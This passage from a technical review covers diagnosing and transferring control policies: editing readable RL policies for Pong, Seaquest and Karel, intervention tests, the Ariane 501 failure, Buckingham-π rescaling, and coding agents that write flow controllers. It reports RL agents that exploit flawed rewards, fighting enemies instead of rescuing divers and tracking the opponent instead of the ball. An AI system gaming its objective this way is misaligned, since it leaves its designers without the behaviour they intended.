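These were faults in the objective, and the researchers recognised them partly because they knew how the games are meant to be played. A readable policy can still provide a useful hint of such a fault. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, ranked the inputs that mattered most in their trees for *Kangaroo* and for *Seaquest*, a submarine game in which the player should rescue divers. Neither the baby kangaroo nor the divers appeared among the most important inputs. The researchers then saw the agents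 fighting monkeys and sharks instead when they watched them play.

### Editing the policy by hand

Retraining changes many parts of a policy at once. Editing a readable policy directly can test a diagnosis more precisely, because the rest of the policy stays the same.

Kohler and colleagues' method, INTERPRETER, copies a neural policy into a small decision tree and prints the tree as a Python program. Each test in the program compares one measurement, or the difference between two, with a constant. Programs with 64 nodes matched or beat the original networks on six of eight Atari games.

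One of the six conditions in their *Pong* program uses the opponent's height. When the ball is roughly in the opponent's half, this condition sends the agent's paddle one way if the opponent's height is at most 0.25 and the other way if it is greater. The researchers replaced the opponent's height with the ball's height in this condition and changed nothing else. The edited program played the ordinary game about as well as before, and it no longer lost performance when the opponent stopped moving after returning the ball.

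The repair is strong evidence for the diagnosis because it changed only one variable, without retraining the policy. The edit was unusually easy because the two heights are nearly identical in ordinary play, so the researchers could swap one for the other without adjusting the constant 0.25. If the ball's height had been on a different scale or had led the paddle's by a longer interval, they would have needed to retune the condition.

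In *Seaquest*, the repair was a single line added at the top of a 32-node program. The line sends the submarine upward whenever the horizontal position of an object called "diver_0" is above zero, which apparently indicates that a diver is aboard. The share of episodes in which the agent saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. The original policy had learned to fight because the game rewards killing enemies but not collecting each diver. The edit corrected the behaviour but not the reward that produced it, so retraining the program on the same reward could undo the improvement. Surfacing also takes time away from fighting, so the edit could lower the official score.

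In *Tennis*, no program with up to 64 nodes matched the original network. The researchers noticed that the network used different strategies above and below the net, so they made a structural repair, with a separate 32-node program for each side and a rule that chooses between them. The combination outperformed single programs with 32 and 64 nodes. It has about as many nodes as the 64-node program, so extra size alone is unlikely to explain the gain.

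The researchers who made these edits had also designed the method. In *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021) instead asked other people to edit policies. Their system, LEAPS, searches for short programs that control Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. Unlike ordinary decision trees, these programs can contain loops, such as "while the way ahead is clear, move".

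Participants with a basic understanding of programming received flawed programs for three robot tasks: adding markers wherever markers already lay, collecting a marker from each corner, and collecting a marker from every square. Three edits raised the average reward by 97.1%, and five edits raised it by 125%.

LEAPS programs averaged 0.81, 0.45 and 0.45 on the three tasks, where the maximum is 1, so the average gain from those scores could be at most about 89%. For the reported percentages to be possible, at least some of the programs that people edited must have started below those averages. The acknowledgements list only three participants in the debugging experiment. A higher reward also doesn't show whether a participant understood the fault or tried changes until one worked.

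Trivedi and colleagues conclude that people can diagnose and improve LEAPS programs by hand, but cannot do the same with neural policies. Their experiment supports the claim about programs, but they did not ask anyone to improve a network. On the task of collecting a marker from every square, a neural policy that took the whole grid as input averaged a reward of 0.90 without any editing, twice the LEAPS average, so someone who only wanted a higher reward might have done better to switch policies.

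Kohler and colleagues asked 19 machine learning practitioners to rate four kinds of *Pong* policy, including how easily they could correct each one. INTERPRETER's program received the highest ratings for explainability, interpretability and trust. But the researchers told participants they did not have to read the policies carefully and gave them no fault to find. The ratings reflect how manageable each policy looked, which may differ from how well people could repair it, especially since people often misjudge rules they can read.

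### Diagnosing a network from the outside

An engineer who can't read a policy can still experiment on it. The simplest post hoc method is attribution, which scores how strongly each measurement influences each command. Jagtap describes how this could work for a controller that suppresses the back-and-forth motion of a shock wave on a wing. If the pressure sensors with the highest scores are near the base of the shock, the policy is probably responding to the motion it is meant to control. If they are where the flow carries no relevant information, the policy may be exploiting an error in the simulator.

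In *Pong*, attribution produced importance maps for the deep networks that highlighted the agent's paddle, the ball and the opponent, which looked sensible. But the maps were too coarse to show how the policy relied on the opponent, so they did not reveal that the policy would fail once the opponent disappeared.

Attribution has a different limit in the case of the pendulum at 40 degrees. It would show that the command changes by 15 N·m per radian of angle and 4 N·m per radian per second of velocity. Both figures are correct, but neither identifies the motor as the cause. Reading the control law has the same limit because it gives the same two numbers.

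Interventions give stronger evidence because an engineer changes something and observes the result. One such intervention is to mask a sensor by replacing its reading with a constant. With the velocity reading fixed at zero, the pendulum swings back and forth about upright without settling, which shows that the controller uses velocity to damp the motion. With the angle reading fixed at zero, the pendulum falls. An engineer could learn this about a neural pendulum controller without inspecting its weights.

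Jagtap also suggests holding an action constant or shifting it in time. For the shock wave, moving the actuation slightly earlier or later in each oscillation would show whether the controller depends on precise timing. Changing the airspeed slightly would help show whether the controller follows the shock or only a signal that usually accompanies it.

An engineer can also measure a hidden delay by adding a known one. The pendulum loop tolerates about 0.22 seconds of total delay. If its swings start to grow when an engineer adds 0.07 seconds, the hardware must already contain a delay of about 0.15 seconds. The same test works on a neural policy if the engineer first uses a simulator to find how much delay the loop tolerates.

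The results of an intervention can be hard to interpret because the policy and the plant affect each other. Masking one sensor changes the commands, which change the plant's motion and therefore all the other readings. The controller may then fail because it has reached unfamiliar states, even if it made little direct use of the masked sensor.

Jagtap's faithfulness test, described earlier, uses this kind of masking to check an explanation. In *Pong*, hiding the opponent made the agent play worse, so the importance maps pass the test for that input. Hiding the ball would be more revealing, because the maps also mark the ball as important, yet an agent that only follows the opponent should play almost as well with the ball hidden.

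Masking one sensor at a time can also miss a dependence when two sensors carry the same information. The policy may keep working when either one is masked, which makes both look unimportant. An engineer would have to mask both together to see that the policy depends on the information they share.

Jagtap recommends repeating these tests in the most accurate simulator available, and eventually in experiments. A simulator that uses little computation may blur a shock wave, and a policy trained in it may learn to exploit the blur. An explanation derived in the same simulator would then describe the blur as part of the flow. Because the fault is in the plant model, a readable policy trained in that simulator could exploit it too. Jagtap proposes these tests for high-speed flows but reports no new experiment that tries them.

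### How well people understand a failing network

In *xSRL*, Shefin, Rahman and colleagues (2025) tested post hoc explanations of an agent's neural policy on 270 people. The agent had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. For each state and action, the researchers estimated the future reward and the risk of a collision. They also drew a graph that grouped similar states and showed how the agent moved between them. Participants saw the estimates, the graph or both.

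Participants watched videos of the agent in normal operation, under interference that made it fail, and under the same interference with a safety mechanism added. They then answered questions about what the agent would do in a risky state, why it had chosen an action, and whether it would reach the goal safely.

| Explanation | Correct answers, unprotected agent | Correct answers, protected agent |
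|---|---|---|
| Reward and risk estimates | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| Graph | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| Both | 60.4% | 77.4% |

With every kind of explanation, people understood the failing agent less well than the protected one. Adding the estimates to the graph helped them understand the protected agent slightly better but didn't help with the failing one, where a diagnosis would be most useful.

The explanations were also less accurate when the agent was under interference. The action in the graph matched the agent's actual action 63.4% of the time in normal operation and 42.8% under interference. With the safety mechanisms added, the match fell to between 32% and 34%. An engineer using the graph to trace a single bad action would often be looking at the wrong action.

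Shefin and colleagues could still make the agent safer. In one repair, a separate safety policy takes over whenever the estimated risk of the chosen action exceeds a threshold. This requires neither retraining the original network nor finding out what in it caused the bad action. It may be enough for an operator who mainly wants to prevent collisions. But the original fault remains, and the safety policy only helps if the risk estimate is high enough when an action is dangerous.

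### The missing comparison

No controlled experiment appears to have tested whether people diagnose failures faster or more accurately with a readable controller than with a neural one. The *Pong* researchers found a real fault by reading a tree, but no second team tried to find it with only the network and a set of interventions. Nobody compared the people who edited LEAPS programs with people working on neural policies, or the 270 people who saw post hoc explanations with people reading a transparent controller.

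Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* that the field had no agreed definitions and no tools for comparing different kinds of readable policy, such as a tree and a program.

A fair experiment would start with a readable controller and a neural controller that perform equally well on the same plant. Researchers would introduce known faults in the sensors, control rule, actuators, plant model and objective. All the engineers would get the same logs and simulator, and those diagnosing the neural controller would also get good tools for masking sensors and shifting actions. The researchers would record how long each engineer took, whether the engineer named the right cause, and whether the repair still worked from new starting states.

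Such an experiment might well find that readability helps only with some faults, such as a reversed sign or a wrong input, where the error is in the text of the rule. If the fault were a weak motor or a biased sensor, both groups would have to compare the log with the physical plant, and the readable controller might offer only a small advantage. It could even slow people down if they searched for a mistake in a rule that had none. Coding agents also complicate the comparison, since they can now read, edit and rerun a controller without a person understanding it.

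### Ariane 501

Engineers traced failures through hand-written control software long before anyone trained a policy. The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket is a well-documented example. On 4 June 1996, the rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. An inquiry board chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions published its report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, on 19 July 1996.

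The board traced the failure back from the rocket's breakup. The rocket broke up because its engine nozzles had swung to their limits and turned it sharply into the airflow. The main computer had commanded this because it treated diagnostic data from the inertial reference system, the unit that measures the rocket's attitude and motion, as flight data. The unit had stopped working properly because its software tried to convert a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, and the number exceeded the maximum of 32,767. The backup unit ran the same software and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier.

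The main computer's control rule was not at fault. Replaying it would have shown a reasonable response to the numbers it received, just as replaying the pendulum law would if the angle sensor were biased.

Engineers had reused the unit's software from Ariane 4, where the number stayed within range. Ariane 5 builds up horizontal speed much faster early in flight. The calculation that failed served no purpose after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight to meet a requirement from Ariane 4.

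Investigators checked this explanation by running the unit's software in a simulation with trajectory data from the flight, which reproduced the failure. They also had telemetry and had recovered both units from the wreckage. Readable code let them trace the failure to one instruction, but it doesn't by itself explain how quickly they diagnosed it.

The same code had been readable before the flight, and its developers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error. They protected four and left three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that those three values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. For the variable that failed, this was true on Ariane 4 but not on Ariane 5. The board found no justification for the decision in the source code, and the unit's specification did not include Ariane 5's trajectory.

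A reviewer could therefore have read the instruction correctly and seen nothing wrong with it. Investigators knew which unit had failed and when, but a reviewer before the flight would have had to pick out this conversion from the rest of the program and ask how large the number would become on a different rocket. The board concluded that a ground test using simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the failure. Such a test would not have required anyone to suspect that line.

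## Transferring a controller by rescaling physical quantities

The Ariane 4 software failed on Ariane 5 partly because a number exceeded a limit that had been safe on the earlier rocket. A controller's constants can similarly become unsuitable when the plant changes, as they do when the pendulum's mass doubles to 2 kg. But if an engineer knows which physical quantities matter, their units are often enough to work out how each constant should change.

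### Why units matter

Dimensional analysis starts from the fact that a physical system behaves the same whatever units we measure it in. Switching from metres to feet changes the number for a pendulum's length but not its motion. Engineers can therefore describe the motion entirely with dimensionless groups, which are combinations of quantities whose units cancel. An angle is dimensionless because it is one length (the arc) divided by another (the radius).

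Suppose a pendulum's period, the time it takes to swing back and forth, depends only on its mass, its length and gravity. The units of these four quantities cancel only in the combination period × √(gravity / length), or a power of it. For small swings this combination has the same value for every pendulum, so a pendulum four times as long takes twice as long to swing, and its mass makes no difference. The value is 2π, which must be found by calculation or experiment because the units don't determine it.

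The general result is the Buckingham π theorem. A relationship among n physical quantities with d independent dimensions, such as mass, length and time, can usually be rewritten as a relationship among n − d dimensionless groups.

*Dimensionless Policies Based on the Buckingham π Theorem* (Girard, 2023) applies this result to control policies. A torque rule that works for any pendulum involves seven quantities: the torque, angle, angular velocity, mass, length, gravity and torque limit. These contain three dimensions, so four dimensionless groups are enough to express the rule. A table of commands for ten values of each of the six inputs would need a million entries. In dimensionless form the rule has three inputs, so the table needs a thousand.

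To build the groups, an engineer picks three quantities that together contain all the dimensions and uses them to cancel the units of the others. Here the three are mass m, length l and gravity g. Torque has units of mass × length² / time². Dividing by m removes the mass, dividing by g removes the time and one length, and dividing by l removes the other length. The dimensionless torque is therefore torque / (m·g·l), where m·g·l is the torque gravity exerts when the pendulum is horizontal. Angular velocity has units of 1 / time, so the engineer multiplies it by √(l/g), which is a time (0.32 seconds for the 1 m pendulum).

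Checking units can expose mistakes in these dimensionless groups. Charvet, Stein and Murray-Smith (2025) print the pendulum's dimensionless torque as torque / (m·g) in *Improving Controller Generalization with Dimensionless Markov Decision Processes*. This expression has units of length, so it would give the wrong scaling for a longer pendulum.

### Two pendulums with the same equation

Newton's law for the upright pendulum is

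m·l²·(angular acceleration) = m·g·l·sin(angle) + u.

Dividing both sides by m·g·l, and counting time in units of √(l/g) instead of seconds, gives

dimensionless angular acceleration = sin(angle) + u / (m·g·l).

The mass and length no longer appear separately, so this equation describes every frictionless pendulum of this kind. Two plants are dynamically similar if all their dimensionless groups match. They then obey the same dimensionless equation, and one moves as a scaled copy of the other. Engineers rely on this similarity when they test small models of ships and aircraft.

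Suppose an engineer wants to use the controller for the 1 kg, 1 m pendulum on a 2 kg, 4 m pendulum. The value of m·g·l rises from 9.81 to 78.5 N·m, a factor of 8, and √(l/g) doubles. The constant k1 is a torque per radian, so it must also rise by a factor of 8. The constant k2 is a torque multiplied by a time, so it must rise by a factor of 8 × 2 = 16.

| Quantity | 1 kg, 1 m | 2 kg, 4 m | Factor | Dimensionless value for both |
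|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 (N·m per radian) | 15 | 120 | 8 | 1.53 |
| k2 (N·m per radian per second) | 4 | 64 | 16 | 1.28 |
| Torque limit (N·m) | 5 | 40 | 8 | 0.51 |
| Longest delay the loop tolerates (s) | 0.223 | 0.445 | 2 | 0.70 |

With these values, the large pendulum behaves like the small one at half the speed. Both recover from rest at up to about 31 degrees, but the large one's swings shrink by 86% every two seconds instead of every second. At 20 degrees, the highest outward speed it can recover from is about 0.27 radians per second, compared with about 0.55 for the small one.

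The original constants fail on the large pendulum. Near upright, gravity pulls it over with about 78.5 N·m per radian, while a k1 of 15 pushes back with only 15 N·m per radian, so it falls even if the motor is strong enough. Scaling only k1, to 120, and leaving k2 at 4 keeps the pendulum up, but its swings shrink by only about 6% per second, compared with 63% when both constants are scaled correctly.

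The dimensionless torque limit also has to match. With a 25 N·m motor instead of a 40 N·m one, it falls from 0.51 to 0.32, and the two pendulums are no longer similar. Gravity's torque exceeds 25 N·m beyond about 19 degrees, so the pendulum can't recover from rest at a larger tilt. No choice of k1 and k2 can raise this limit back to the original 31 degrees.

Timing matters most when an engineer moves a controller to a smaller system. A delay of 0.15 seconds is acceptable on the 1 m pendulum, but a similar pendulum 0.25 m long moves twice as fast and tolerates only about 0.11 seconds. With the same 0.15-second delay, the shorter pendulum's swings would grow, even if the engineer had scaled the gains and torque limit correctly.

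### Exact transfer of any policy

An engineer can get the same result without changing the constants, by converting the controller's inputs and outputs instead:

1. Measure the new plant, and make the measurements dimensionless using the new plant's mass, length and gravity.
2. Convert them into the old plant's units and feed them to the old policy, which stays exactly as it was.
3. Make the resulting command dimensionless using the old plant's values, then convert it into the new plant's units.

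Suppose the large pendulum is tilted by 0.1 radians and moving outward at 0.2 radians per second. The small pendulum is in the same dimensionless state when it has the same tilt and is moving outward at 0.4 radians per second. The original law gives a torque of 15 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.4 = 3.1 N·m towards upright, and multiplying by 8 gives 24.8 N·m for the large pendulum. The law with the new constants gives the same torque, 120 × 0.1 + 64 × 0.2 = 24.8 N·m.

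The engineer can follow all of these steps without knowing how the policy works internally. Girard proves that the method works for any physically meaningful policy, including an opaque one whose commands jump abruptly. (A chess-playing policy would not qualify, because its inputs have no physical units.) The proof treats every constant that defines the control problem as part of the problem's "context". For the pendulum, these constants are the mass, length, gravity, torque limit and the weights in the cost that the policy should minimise.

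By the Buckingham theorem, a general policy that takes the context as an input can be written in dimensionless form. If two contexts have the same dimensionless values, they need the same dimensionless policy, and an engineer only has to convert its units. For the pendulum, this gives

new policy(angle, velocity) = (G_new / G_old) × old policy(angle, velocity × ω_old / ω_new),

where G is m·g·l and ω is √(g/l). If the old policy was optimal for its context, the new one is optimal too.

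If the plant, its limits and the timing match, the large pendulum's motion will be a scaled copy of the small one's, whatever the cost is. The cost weights have to match only if the engineer wants the new policy to be optimal under the new cost.

Girard checked the result on two simulated systems. The first was a pendulum that has to swing up with a limited motor, at a cost of

J = ∫ (q²·angle² + torque²) dt,

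where a larger q puts more weight on errors in the angle. There were nine contexts in three groups of three. Each group had a standard pendulum, one twice as long and one twice as heavy, with the torque limit and q adjusted so that all three were dynamically similar.

Girard computed the best policy for each context separately, as a table of torques covering a grid of 501 angles by 501 velocities. Each table has about 251,000 entries, too many for anyone to read in full. Within each group, the three tables were the same after scaling, apart from small errors caused by the grid. An engineer could therefore have computed one table and scaled it for the other two pendulums.

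The second system was a car that had to reach a target position on a slippery road. The controller sets the slip of the front wheel, which is how much the wheel's rotation differs from free rolling. Braking or accelerating shifts weight between the axles, which limits how hard the car can do either. Girard used wheelbases of 1, 2 and 3 m, and the policies matched again when the centre of gravity and cost weight were in the same proportion to the wheelbase.

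Slip is already dimensionless, so only the inputs need converting. If the policy for a car with a 2 m wheelbase sets a certain slip when the car is 10 m from the target and moving at 5 m/s, a similar car half as long should use the same slip when it is 5 m from the target and moving at about 3.5 m/s.

These tests confirm the theorem under ideal conditions, where the simulated plants match exactly and have no hidden quantities. Pascoa, Lalonde and Girard (2025), in *Zero-Shot Policy Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Buckingham's Pi Theorem*, scaled neural policies and tested one on hardware. They trained a network in simulation to swing up a pendulum, then ran it on a real one built from a motor, a carbon tube and movable weights. The masses ranged from 0.74 to 1.73 kg, the lengths from 0.31 to 0.44 m and the torque limits from 0.93 to 3.1 N·m.

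In the original setup, the motor's limit was about 41% of m·g·l. Two of the other combinations kept that proportion, so they were similar to the original. Scaling gave better results across the range of pendulums than using the network unchanged, which Pascoa and colleagues call naive transfer.

They also rescaled a neural policy that someone else had trained to make HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot, run forward. The scaled policy performed as well on similar robots as on the original, and did better than the unscaled one across a wider range of masses and leg lengths. Neither policy needed retraining.

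Researchers can also train a policy in dimensionless form from the start. Charvet and colleagues did this for a pendulum and a cart-pole, using a learned model of the plant. Their policy was a network of smooth, overlapping response functions. They trained each policy on a single plant, but the dimensionless policies worked over a wider range of masses and lengths than the ordinary ones. Charvet and colleagues say the main weakness is that the engineer has to know the plant's changing properties throughout deployment. For example, a robot that picks up an unknown load can't scale its policy correctly until it has estimated the load's mass.

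### Model predictive control without units

*Direct transfer of optimized controllers to similar systems using dimensionless MPC* (Kir Hromatko, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to model predictive control, the method behind the controller that Mitrai's tree copies. They rewrote the controller's optimisation problem without units, including the plant model, the cost function, the limits and the time between commands. If two control problems become identical when written this way, a solution to one also solves the other.

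In the first test by Kir Hromatko and colleagues, a cart had to swing up a pole and balance it. The system has two dimensionless groups: the ratio of the pole's mass to the cart's, and a group that combines friction, the cart's mass and the pole's length. The researchers assumed that friction and gravity were fixed, so keeping the second group the same requires the cart's mass to be proportional to the square root of the pole's length. The pole's mass must then change by the same factor to preserve the ratio. If the pole is 5 m long instead of 0.8 m, the cart and pole must therefore each be 2.5 times as heavy, and the time between commands must be 2.5 times as long.

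The controller planned only five steps ahead, too few to plan a swing-up. The researchers added a neural network to set the pole's target angle and trained the network by reinforcement learning. Partway through training, they switched from the 0.8 m pole to a similar plant with a pole of either 0.1 m or 5 m.

Over five runs, the dimensionless controller kept improving with data from the new plant, while the ordinary controller had to start learning almost from scratch. Even when fully trained, the ordinary controller failed to swing up the pole after a slight change of scale. Both versions performed differently just after the switch, which the researchers attribute to randomness in the policy.

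The second test used a simulated race car. An automatic search tuned how heavily the controller weighed progress along the track, distance from the centre line and heading error over 50 trials with a 6 cm, 43 g car. Kir Hromatko and colleagues then used the same settings for a 4 m, 1,500 kg car on an enlarged track, without any data from the large car. The large car immediately followed a path similar to a known fastest racing line.

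In both tests, the controller and the simulator used the same model of the plant, so unmodelled effects could not disrupt the match. A physical model car and a full-size car would probably differ in more than scale. Pascoa and colleagues cite an earlier project in which a controller tuned on a small vehicle needed further tuning in a full-scale simulation, probably because some of the vehicle's properties could not be matched exactly.

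### When plants are only partly similar

If the dimensionless groups differ, the theorem does not guarantee that a scaled policy will work. Girard identifies one case in which an approximate transfer should still be safe, which is when the policy hardly depends on the group that differs. Fluid dynamicists use the same idea when they ignore the compressibility of air at speeds below about 0.3 times the speed of sound. Girard uses the term "regime" for the range of conditions where such a simplification holds.

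For the pendulum swing-up, the quantities that must match for two pendulums to share a policy depend on R, the torque limit divided by the cost weight q. If R is at least about 10, the cost discourages large torques so strongly that the policy almost never reaches the limit, so q/(m·g·l) has to match but the torque limits don't. If R is below about 0.1, the policy almost always applies the maximum torque in one direction or the other, so only the dimensionless torque limit has to match. Between these values, both have to match. Girard estimated the two thresholds from calculated policies, so they are approximate and apply only to this task.

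The hand-designed pendulum law has a similar regime. With a k1 of 120, the large pendulum needs at most 25 N·m of torque when released from rest at less than about 12 degrees. Within that range, a 25 N·m motor applies the same torque as a 40 N·m motor would, and the pendulum moves as a scaled copy of the small one. Between about 12 and 19 degrees, the pendulum with the 25 N·m motor still recovers, but more slowly. Beyond about 19 degrees, it falls.

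Pascoa and colleagues propose measuring how far apart two contexts are by the straight-line distance between their dimensionless values. A distance of zero means the contexts are similar. But the distance doesn't show whether a mismatch will help or hurt. For the large pendulum, a 25 N·m motor and a 55 N·m motor are equally far from the matching value of 40 N·m. The weaker motor cuts the recoverable angle from 31 to 19 degrees, while the stronger one raises it to about 44.

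Pascoa and colleagues found the same asymmetry. Extra torque didn't harm the simulated pendulum, because the policy didn't use it, and a longer body made HalfCheetah less likely to flip over. They didn't use body length for scaling, so a robot with an unusually long or short body got a policy scaled for the nearest similar robot. This generally worked better than no scaling, but the policy was no longer guaranteed to be optimal. They suggest first testing an unscaled policy on different systems. If it tolerates a change in some direction, such as a longer body, the scaled policy should tolerate the corresponding change too.

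Rescaling can lose much of its benefit when systems match imperfectly, as results from real vehicles show. In *Using the Buckingham π Theorem for Multi-System Transfer Learning*, Therrien, Lecompte and Girard (2023) pooled data from three small cars to predict where each would stop after braking and steering. They tested models of the cars' motion, not control policies. By their measure, the dimensionless model was 480% more accurate than the ordinary one in a simple simulation without skidding, but only 11% more accurate with data from hard braking by the real cars.

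The simple simulation depended only on speed, deceleration, steering angle and wheelbase, so the scaling could account for every difference between the cars. The real cars also differed in weight distribution, with the front wheels carrying about 57% of the weight on the smallest car but 30% on the one with the longest wheelbase. Real measurements are also noisier, so the imperfect match may not explain the whole drop.

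### What readability adds

An engineer can transfer a policy by scaling without reading it. The method works for Girard's tables of 251,000 entries and for neural networks, as well as for a two-term formula. If a readable controller transfers well after an engineer has scaled its inputs and outputs, the success may be due to the scaling rather than the readability. A fair comparison would apply the same scaling to a neural network.

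To scale a policy, the engineer needs to understand the plant well enough to list every quantity that matters, with its units and its value on both plants. If the list leaves out friction or a delay, the scaled policy may fail, and the conversion will not reveal the omission.

Reading the policy can still help with mismatches. In dimensionless form, the pendulum stays up only if k1/(m·g·l) is greater than 1, and for the original pendulum this ratio is 1.53. An engineer can see from this that the unscaled law will hold a 1 m pendulum of up to about 1.53 kg, as long as the tilt is small and the motor is strong enough. With a network, the engineer would have to find this limit by testing different masses or measuring how the network's torque changes with angle near upright. Kir Hromatko and colleagues suggest estimating the effect of each mismatch by sensitivity analysis, changing one group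 slightly and measuring the change in performance. Sensitivity analysis works for any controller, so a readable policy saves some effort here but isn't essential.

A formula that includes the plant's properties offers more, because an engineer can use it even when two plants aren't similar. Girard gives an example from classical control theory. For a pendulum near upright with no torque limit, and with the same cost as in the swing-up task, the best value of k1 is

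k1 = m·g·l + √((m·g·l)² + q²).

With q at 10 N·m, this gives about 23.8 for the small pendulum. If q stays at 10 N·m for the large pendulum, the two problems aren't similar, because q/(m·g·l) has changed. Scaling the old constant by 8 gives about 191, which keeps the pendulum upright but isn't optimal, while putting the new mass and length into the formula gives the correct value, about 158. If q had also risen by a factor of 8, both methods would have given the same answer.

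This advantage comes from the formula's derivation. The original pendulum law is just as easy to read, but the number 15 doesn't show how k1 should change with mass or length.

Reading a policy can also show which quantities need rescaling. Hein and colleagues' formula for a real cart-pole uses measurements from seven, eight and nine steps earlier. An engineer who moves it to a similar plant with a pole four times as long must double the length of each step, or those measurements will come from the wrong point in the motion. A network that uses past measurements needs the same change, but the engineer would have to learn this from the documentation or the surrounding code. The 0.5 radian threshold at which Bosio and Mueller's swing-up program switches to the linear law can stay the same because it is an angle.

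A reader may also catch an error in a controller's formula before anyone transfers it to other systems. Girard's printed formula for the torque in the classical example omits the minus sign, so under the paper's equation of motion it would push the pendulum over. The appendix has the correct sign. The proof of exact transfer doesn't depend on the sign, so scaling the printed version would make every similar pendulum fall in the same way.

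The choice of groups can also matter, whether a person or a learning algorithm works with them. *AI Buckingham* (2026) notes that the theorem allows infinitely many sets of groups that are formally equivalent but may differ greatly in how easy they are to interpret and how relevant they are to the result. Therrien and colleagues gave their braking model one extra group, related to how fast the car turns. The model could already have calculated this group from its other inputs, but adding it raised the improvement over the ordinary model from 480% to 917% in simulation and from 11% to 28% on the real cars. The researchers chose the group using their knowledge of how cars turn, and the model that used it was opaque and built from many decision trees.

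Jagtap suggests that dimensionless inputs could make a flow controller portable across Mach numbers (the flow's speed divided by the speed of sound). But the Mach number is itself a dimensionless group, so flows with different Mach numbers aren't dynamically similar. Dimensionless inputs can remove the effects of size and units, but a policy trained at Mach 0.7 may still fail at Mach 0.8, where shock waves may appear or move. An engineer would also need evidence that the best policy barely depends on the Mach number over that range, as Girard's pendulum policy barely depends on the torque limit when R is large.

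## Reusing the form of a control law and retuning its constants

Many pairs of real systems, such as flows at different Mach numbers, differ too much for exact scaling. An engineer can still keep the form of the control law (its inputs and how it combines them) and refit the constants on the new system.

If the 1 kg pendulum's mass doubles but its motor stays the same, the dimensionless torque limit falls from 0.51 to about 0.25, so exact scaling no longer applies. The two-term law still works if k1 is above 19.6, but only for releases from rest at up to about 15 degrees. The law's form expresses the hypothesis that the motor should oppose both tilt and movement, which is true for both pendulums.

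Other changes require a different form of control law. If a steady wind pushes the original pendulum with a torque of 1 N·m, the pendulum comes to rest leaning about 11 degrees. Doubling k1 cuts the lean to about 3 degrees, but no choice of k1 and k2 removes it. The usual fix is to add the accumulated-error term of a PID controller.

### How coding agents search for flow controllers

Garnier and colleagues tested this kind of reuse on simulated fluid flows in July 2026. They first needed some explicit laws, which they got from coding agents. An agent worked in a loop:

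1. Inspect the available measurements, the allowed commands, the reward and the length of a run.
2. Write a short controller, such as a feedback law with a delay.
3. Run it in the simulator and record the score, the commands and any failures in a search record.
4. Use the record to revise the constants or the structure, and repeat until the simulation budget runs out.
5. Remove parts that don't help, then test the surviving controller on new random starts or longer runs.

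The agent was not allowed to use neural networks, change the simulator or read its hidden variables. It had the same number of simulator steps as the reinforcement learning runs it was compared with. It could abandon a bad controller early to try more candidates, but the steps already used still counted. The step budget excluded the language model's computation, which cost about $12 per environment for the main agent, and anything the model had learned about flow control from its training data.

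Six of the 13 environments came from FluidGym, a set of simulated flows introduced by Becktepe, Franz and colleagues (2026) in *Plug-and-Play Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Large-Scale Flow Control*, and the other seven came from a simpler suite. The best explicit controller beat the best neural policy in eight environments, matched it in two and did worse in three. Average normalised scores on the simpler suite varied by agent, from 0.50 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro to 1.13 for OpenAI's Codex.

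One of the strongest results was for a turbulent flow between two walls, where the explicit controller cut drag by nearly 40% and the best network by about 30%. At each point on a wall, before some smoothing, the command is

−0.264·(velocity away from the wall) + 0.211·(velocity along the channel),

with both velocities measured relative to their averages and divided by their typical variation. The first term resembles opposition control, a standard method that blows or sucks fluid at the wall to counter the motion just above it. The agent may therefore have started from a known law. It did add something useful, because removing the second term reduced the score to between 0.10 and 0.16.

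More measurements did not always help the search. For a cylinder in a flow, the agent's best controller scored −0.124 with the ordinary sensors but −0.333 with information from the whole flow field. In a convection problem, new searches did about as well with 48 measurements as with 192, but worse with 12.

Some of the controllers are also easier to understand than others. Two of them don't use measurements. One follows a schedule defined by 18 numbers, and the other alternates between two commands every 42 steps. Both are easy to read, but neither can respond to a disturbance.

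### The falling-film controller, term by term

In one of the simpler environments, a thin film of liquid runs down a surface and forms waves. The controller uses five jets to keep the film's height even. It receives flow rates from a short window upstream of each jet, while the reward depends on the film's height downstream. A wave takes time to travel from the window to the downstream region, so a jet that responded at once would act too early.

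For each jet, the controller calculates four features from the flow rates, which equal 1 in an undisturbed film:

- **Mean:** the average flow rate minus 1.
- **Slope:** the last reading in the window minus the first.
- **Curvature:** the middle reading minus the average of the first and last, which is positive at a crest and negative at a trough.
- **Last point:** the last reading minus 1.

It combines them into a single number that describes the wave's shape:

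shape = mean − 0.585·slope + 0.922·curvature − 0.228·last point.

The command for jet number j is then

command = −0.348·(shape 11 steps ago)·0.95^(j−1) + 0.026.

Suppose a window has just three readings, 1.0, 1.3 and 1.0, with a crest in the middle. The mean is 0.1, the curvature is 0.3 and the other two features are zero, which gives a shape of about 0.38. Eleven steps later, the command for the first jet is about −0.10. A trough of the same size gives about +0.16, so the jet acts in the opposite direction.

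The factor 0.95^(j−1) makes each jet respond slightly less than the one before it. The controller sets commands smaller than 0.05 to zero, which stops the jets reacting to tiny ripples. It then smooths the result by adding 16% of the new command to 84% of the previous one.

Garnier and colleagues warn against treating these coefficients as a physical model of the film. They put more weight on the structure of the law, which is to describe the wave, wait for it to travel, and then act. They also call the curvature term dominant and conclude that a wave's shape is more informative than the flow rate itself. The formula alone doesn't show this, because the mean has a slightly larger coefficient (1 compared with 0.922) and each term's contribution also depends on how much its feature varies.

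### Three transfers

For each transfer, Garnier and colleagues gave the agent the old controller's source code and search record, then let it search again on the new plant. For the first two transfers below, they also reported frozen scores, which come from running the old controller with no further tuning.

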